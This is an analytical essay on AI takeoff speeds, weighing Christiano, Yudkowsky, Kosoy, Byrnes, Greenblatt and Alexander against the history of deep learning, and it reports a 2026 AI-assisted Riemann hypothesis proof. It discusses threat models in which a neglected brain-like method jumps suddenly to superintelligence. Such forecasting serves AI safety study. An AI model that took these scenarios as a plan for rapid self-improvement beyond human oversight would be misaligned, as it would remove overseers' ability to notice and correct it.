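Paul Christiano argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that the change would be gradual. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could destroy humanity, does not expect an intermediate period in which output doubles over four years. The two argued about this in a long exchange of messages (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

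Much of the argument was about spending. Christiano thinks that large gains are easier on problems that have received little funding. He thinks AlphaGo jumped ahead because a large laboratory took on a task where individual programmers had held the record, and that even this jump amounted to only a few years of progress. He roughly estimated that by 2021 the world was spending $10 billion a year on AI research, and he expected the figure to reach trillions before AI transformed the economy. Yudkowsky replied that such totals are misleading, because breakthroughs often come from a prototype outside the main areas of investment. The Wright brothers' plane cost a tiny fraction of what the world spent on transport.

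Christiano conceded that a newcomer who improves faster than the leaders can win by a wide margin. The margin depends on whether people first try the new method when it is far ahead or when it is still slightly worse, and he was betting on "slightly worse". The margin in the example of the two crossing curves also depends on when people first try the new method.

In the discussion that followed, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, objected that Christiano's view is hard to prove wrong because its predictions depend on where one draws the boundary of a field. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight at the time of the Wright brothers, but more were working on flight in general, which included balloons and airships. If some "technology X" overtakes today's AI, a defender of Christiano's view can say afterwards that hardly anyone was working on technology X. AlexNet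 fits her complaint well, since computer vision was an established field in 2012 but only a handful of groups were training deep convolutional networks on graphics processors.

Another participant suggested that progress comes in jumps in narrow fields but looks smooth in broad ones because the jumps average out. Kosoy liked this answer but asked what should be averaged. On some measures, the Manhattan Project was a small step for military technology as a whole, but its effects were enormous.

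Kosoy distinguishes new ideas from improvements to existing technology. In her view, the first version of a new idea is often only slightly better than the old method because many details still need work, so the idea changes the rate of progress without causing a sudden jump. Extrapolation therefore works only until the next new idea. She gave the start of deep learning as an example, and would not have been very surprised by another such change within ten years. The ImageNet record supports her account of deep learning, but new ideas don't always change the rate of progress. Another participant pointed out that chip designers have needed a series of new ideas just to keep transistors shrinking at the usual rate.

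### Christiano's reply and the record

Christiano answered that a new method is usually worse than the old one at first. He argued that in small fields nobody pays attention until the new method pulls ahead, but in large fields people notice well before then and invest a significant fraction of what the old method receives. A forecaster can therefore track the progress of both methods and estimate when the new one will catch up. He gave solar power, digital computers, early cars and deep learning as examples.

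Deep learning's history allows a check on the last of these.

| Field | How networks started out | Crossing | Investment before the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Lost to Gaussian mixtures in the 1990s | 2011 | A few researchers and student interns at Microsoft |
| Photographs | About level with SVMs on digits in 1998; absent from the leading ImageNet entries until 2012 | 2012 | Google's new deep-learning laboratory; very little from vision groups |
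| Translation | Behind in 2015, with 18.9 BLEU points against 22.0 | 2016 | Teams at Google and in Montreal, from 2014 |

The claim that new methods start out worse holds up well. The claim about investment holds for translation but only partly for speech, where Microsoft took the networks seriously early on but had very few people working on them. It fails for vision, where companies began bidding for researchers only after AlexNet had won, too late for investment to serve as a warning. Cireşan's group had provided an earlier warning by winning a series of contests, but few vision researchers acted on it.

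Christiano could reply that image recognition was one of the small fields, since only six teams entered in 2012. But he had named deep learning as an example of the opposite, so this would be the redrawing of boundaries that Kosoy complained about. A better defence is that he had a later crossing in mind. In 2021 he called deep learning "currently useless for virtually all tasks" and expected it to overtake both people and other software fairly soon. Billions of dollars did arrive in advance of that crossing.

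Kosoy replied that one then has to track maturity as well as time. A technology goes from an idea to a proof of concept, then to a laboratory record, then to a commercial product, and it can pass its rivals at one stage years before it does so at the next. She added that a dangerous AI might not need the commercial stage, because much of the work between a prototype and a product goes into things like user interfaces.

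The two disagreed less than the argument suggests. Christiano gave about a 30% chance that economic output would double within one year without first doubling over a four-year period. He thought AI was reasonably likely to look fairly different within 20 years, but unlikely to within five.

### From "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, expects a much more abrupt change than either of them described. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, which he defines as AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially all domains. He expects a different, brain-like method to go from seeming irrelevant to reaching superintelligence in zero to two years.

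His evidence that such a method exists is the human cortex, whose roughly 100 million repeating units he thinks run more or less one learning algorithm. The plan for the whole brain has to fit in a fairly small genome, and humans with that same design, unmodified, went on to invent farming, science and rockets. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found.

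Byrnes makes two further claims that imply the overtake would be sudden. The first is that the method would need very little compute. Byrnes guesses a thousandth of what it took to train the LLMs of 2022, and possibly little enough for a single gaming card to supply, though that might take many months. The second is that going from the method's first impressive results to superintelligence would take very little further work, between zero and 30 person-years. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on LLMs, puts the figure for the same stretch at millions of person-years.

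The second claim rests on a difference in how the systems learn. LLMs get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but leaves them near the limit of what people already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in Go, so most of the work would come before anyone found it useful. Once it could reach human understanding, its designers could give it more units, run it faster and copy it. Until then it would look much as probabilistic programming does now, with a few benchmark wins, some niche uses and enthusiastic supporters.

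That is a fair description of neural networks in 2005, and Byrnes points out that all of deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012. But his account fits what happened before AlexNet much better than what happened after it. Three people took deep networks from the margins of vision research to a record result on ImageNet, with help from an earlier generation's ideas and Li's photographs. Most of the improvement on ImageNet came over the next three years, from dozens of teams, and networks did not win at translation until 2016. Byrnes can say that this slow spread is no guide because deep learning never had the core he is looking for. He may be right, but then deep learning supports only his claim about neglect, not his claim about speed.

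Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading LLM of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. His figure of a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²², which would have taken AlexNet's two graphics cards about 200 years at peak speed. Even if someone had known the secret in 2012, the hardware was too slow for them to use it on anything like AlexNet's budget.

In July 2026 Byrnes added a note about a common counterargument, which says that LLMs improved through a long tail of small algorithmic gains, adding up to a very large factor over many years, and that a new method might need the same. Byrnes calls this account of LLMs somewhat misleading. Where it is true, he says, it is because LLMs rely on data and compute in a way that a brain-like method would not. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support him on LLMs, because most of the gains they can account for come from two changes whose value grows with compute.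 Nobody can yet test his claim about a brain-like method.

### Would weaker versions come first?

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied to Byrnes that a weaker version of the new paradigm would come before the complete one. Researchers would have worked out only some of the brain's tricks. They would combine this incomplete method with LLMs, and its benefits would blend into the existing trend of AI progress. The first useful version would also use compute inefficiently. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a far larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

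Greenblatt also doubts that a simple core implies quick progress. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, yet they took many years to reach their present level. AlphaZero is not such a good precedent for Byrnes's argument, because Go and chess programs took years to pass through the range of human ability. Greenblatt estimates that AlphaZero gained two to four standard deviations of human skill for each tenfold increase in compute, so going from a skilled player to far beyond the best would take 30 to 300 times as much. For AI in general, he expects about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of the top humans. At that rate, getting three standard deviations past the best human would alone take about 300 times the compute.

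Byrnes answered that weaker versions will exist, but he starts measuring only when the new method does something impressive that LLMs cannot, and he thinks it will be nearly finished by then. He also doubts that mixing in imitation would help. In his example, Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand and asks what he means. If a part of her brain made her repeat Bob's words in similar situations, it would interfere with her learning.

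He then offered an imperfect analogy, with LLMs as the older Go programs and the new paradigm as AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that this suggests a different story from Byrnes's, one in which LLMs would already be doing a substantial share of human work and the new method would pass the best humans over a year or two, using vast computing resources rather than in somebody's basement.

Another commenter brought up evolution, which can only keep changes that are useful at the time. If the brain depends on, say, 20 innovations, each probably helped on its own, so researchers who had found five of them should already have some useful results. A third commenter disagreed, using the steam engine as an example. Engineers developed it through a series of cruder working machines, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in.

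The history of deep learning supports Greenblatt's view of the technology, since weaker versions of AlexNet had existed since 1989 and speech and translation groups first used networks inside their older systems. It also supports Byrnes's view of people, because most vision researchers saw the weaker versions and drew no conclusion from them. Early versions of a new paradigm could therefore be public for years and its success could still surprise people, though only those who had not been paying attention.

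### The Riemann hypothesis as an example

One objection to Byrnes is that if a far better method existed, somebody would have found it already, given the money on offer. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rather rare in technologies with extreme profit potential, but he lists some ideas that arrived late, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how often prime numbers occur, which was still unproved in June 2025 even though a proof would have earned $1 million and lasting fame. He adds that the proof need not be complicated, since many proofs that are elegant in hindsight were very hard to find.

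On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's LLM. The proof was 17 million lines long and written for the proof checker Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Byrnes has lost his example of an unsolved problem, but his main point survives, because an idea that many able people badly wanted stayed missing for 167 years. The evidence on elegance is mixed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages in ordinary form, and that one number theorist said it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But within five days Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude had rewritten the Lean proof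 in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) confirms that the short version passes the same checks. It may shrink further. If it needs 50 years of number theory, though, nobody could have found this particular proof in 1970. A new AI paradigm might be missing for the same reason, and Byrnes allows for this when he compares it to nuclear chain reactions, which had to wait for nuclear physics.

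The proof is stronger evidence against another of Byrnes's predictions. In 2025 he expected LLMs to remain research aids, like Google or a programming library, and never to become autonomous researchers. Alpöge guided Claude for months, so this work was not autonomous. But in October OpenAI had released hundreds of mathematical results, most of which, according to Torres, came from a single prompt. Byrnes also said he wouldn't much care if LLMs did discover the next paradigm, because his worry is about what happens afterwards, but whether they can discover it matters a good deal for when it arrives.

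Well-informed people had misjudged when the Riemann hypothesis would be solved. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. A panel of forecasters with good records gave a 10% chance that another of the seven Millennium problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, would be solved by the end of the year. Williams also warns that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond mathematics and code. Finding a new learning algorithm involves both, but it also involves experiments, and a proof checker can't certify their results.

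### How long until the next paradigm?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander estimated how long a new paradigm might take to arrive. He was answering people who say that LLMs can never match human intelligence, that AI therefore needs a new paradigm, and that the danger is therefore remote. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something can be expected to last about as long again as it already has. The transformer, the basic design of LLMs, dates from 2017, so the rule gives about nine more years until an advance of that size. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives about 16 more years until an advance as big as deep learning.

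He puts a 25% chance on the first kind of advance within three years and on the second within five. The figures match a simple formula. If a years have passed since the last advance, the chance that the next one comes within t years is

P(t) = t / (a + t)

Setting P to one quarter gives t = a/3. The formula also gives the long end of the range, which Alexander leaves out.

| Chance of a new advance | As big as the transformer (a = 9) | As big as deep learning (a = 16) |
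|---|---|---|
| 25% | within 3 years | within about 5 years |
| 50% | within 9 years | within 16 years |
| 75% | within 27 years | within 48 years |

The formula follows from the assumption that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between two advances. Its only information about AI is the date of the last advance. Alexander's list of landmarks jumps from multi-layer networks in 1967 to deep learning in 2010, and the rule would have predicted badly during that gap. Someone who used it in 1970 would have put even odds on a new paradigm by 1973 and only 7% on a wait until 2010 or later. In 2009 the same person would have put even odds on a new paradigm by 2051 and a 2% chance on one by 2010, when Alexander says it arrived. Just after an advance, the rule gives an early date for the next one, and each year without an advance pushes that date back.

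The answer also depends on when deep learning began and what counts as a paradigm. The middle estimate of 16 years falls to 14 if deep learning began with AlexNet and rises to 20 if it began with the 2006 pretraining paper. Alexander's list also includes models that reason step by step before answering, which he dates to 2024. The rule gives a 25% chance of another advance of that size within eight months.

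Alexander calls his figure a useful upper bound because he thinks the true wait is probably shorter, since the number of researchers is growing very fast and AI will soon contribute. But his rule leaves a one-in-four chance of waiting more than 27 years, so it does not set an upper bound. His argument still succeeds against the people he was answering, because needing a new paradigm is no reason to assume a delay of many decades.

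He also predicts that if LLMs stop improving, the leading companies will spend a few confused months trying ideas they already had, and progress will then continue from the same place at the same rate. Progress in image recognition did not stay at the same rate when deep learning arrived, and extrapolating the trend from before AlexNet would have predicted far slower progress than occurred.

### What has changed since 2012

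Far more money is at stake now than in 2012, which makes a sudden overtake less likely. Two graduate students and their adviser could take the record then with two gaming cards. A newcomer today has to beat models that cost enormous sums to train, so only an extremely efficient method could win on its first appearance. Companies also have more reason to test possible rivals early, but they may not test all of them. Alexander expects the leading laboratories not to risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs still improve with scale, and Byrnes expects a new method to get little attention or revenue until it does something LLMs can't. The extra money offers the least protection against a sudden overtake by the kind of method Byrnes describes, which looks useless until it is almost complete.

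The growth in the number of researchers supports the same conclusion. A participant in the Kosoy discussion proposed that progress in a field is jumpier when its discoveries are lumpy, and smoother when more effort goes into finding them. Effort has grown a great deal since six teams entered the ImageNet contest. But it makes progress smoother only if it is spread across different approaches, and ten thousand people improving LLMs will not notice a rival method sooner than a hundred would. A promising method also improves faster when more researchers turn to it. Neural translation went from behind to well ahead between one yearly test and the next, and a larger field could do that in less time. More researchers might therefore make the jumps smaller but also shorten the warning before them.

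Probably the most important difference is that a new method could now use existing computing power at once, which makes a sudden overtake more likely. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, and Alexander attributes most of that time to scaling up. The data centres now exist, and although they are busy with LLMs, a company that believed in something better could reassign them quickly. On the crossing curves, a neglected method with a steeper slope makes a bigger jump the more compute it gets at its first serious trial. AlexNet benefited from this in a small way, since gaming cards able to train it had been on sale for several years. By Greenblatt's argument, abundant compute could also make a sudden overtake less likely, because it lets people run inefficient early versions and learn from them, provided somebody thinks those versions are worth running.

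AI that helps with research probably also makes an overtake more sudden, at least in calendar time, because it could shorten both the search for a new idea and the work of improving it. Williams notes that the Riemann proof resembles the kind of mathematical optimisation that goes into better AI models, but adds that nobody knows whether it is a sign of faster progress to come. AI could also make an overtake more gradual. If it lowers the cost of experiments, researchers can try neglected methods while these are still slightly worse, as Christiano expected. And if AI speeds up progress on LLMs at the same time, a given improvement equals fewer years of the earlier trend, so it would count as a smaller jump by AI Impacts' method.

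Outsiders may be surprised by progress that insiders expected. Christiano said in 2021 that most apparent jumps now came from private projects that put in perhaps 20 person-years before announcing anything, and he thought even these were becoming rarer. The Riemann proof took months of work inside one company, and prediction markets gave it low odds until it appeared.

### One case, chosen because it succeeded

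People discuss deep learning because it succeeded, and they rarely write histories of the methods that stayed neglected, whose supporters may have been just as confident as Hinton and LeCun. To estimate the chance that a marginal method will overtake LLMs, one would need to know how many methods were marginal in, say, 1995 and what became of them. That list would be hard to compile even now, partly because failures lead to few papers, as the early failures of deep networks did.

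A participant in the Kosoy discussion made a similar point about start-ups. The average return on all start-ups, including the many that fail, is better evidence of how easily small companies can beat large ones in crowded markets than a few famous successes are. If start-ups earn 10% on average when the rest of the economy earns 5%, the successes look like ordinary rewards for risk. If start-ups earn 100%, ordinary rewards for risk don't explain the difference. Nobody has the equivalent figure for research programmes in AI.

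Adding more cases doesn't help much, because AI has had perhaps three changes of leading method since the 1980s. Statistical methods displaced hand-written rules, kernel methods displaced neural networks in machine-learning research, and deep learning displaced the methods of the 2000s. Only the last involved anything like a jump, and only in some fields. Even if the three changes were independent, one abrupt change out of three would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91% for the true rate. Speech, vision and translation don't count as separate confirmations, because the same method succeeded in all three, using the same kind of chip and often the work of the same few people, many of them Hinton's students.

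People who compare AI with earlier technologies disagree about which ones to choose, a dispute Alexander calls "reference class tennis". One side says that AI will develop slowly because it is an economic change like the Industrial Revolution, and the other says that it will develop fast because it is an invention like the nuclear bomb. In Alexander's parody, AI will be slow because it sits in a hard case like a turtle, and fast because it is dangerous like a tiger. Yudkowsky's favourite comparisons were Bitcoin, nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, AlphaGo and the step from chimpanzees to humans. Christiano preferred chess programs, ships, computers and world output. Deep learning could go on either list, depending on whether one looks at the ImageNet result of October 2012 or at the 23 years of convolutional networks that preceded it.
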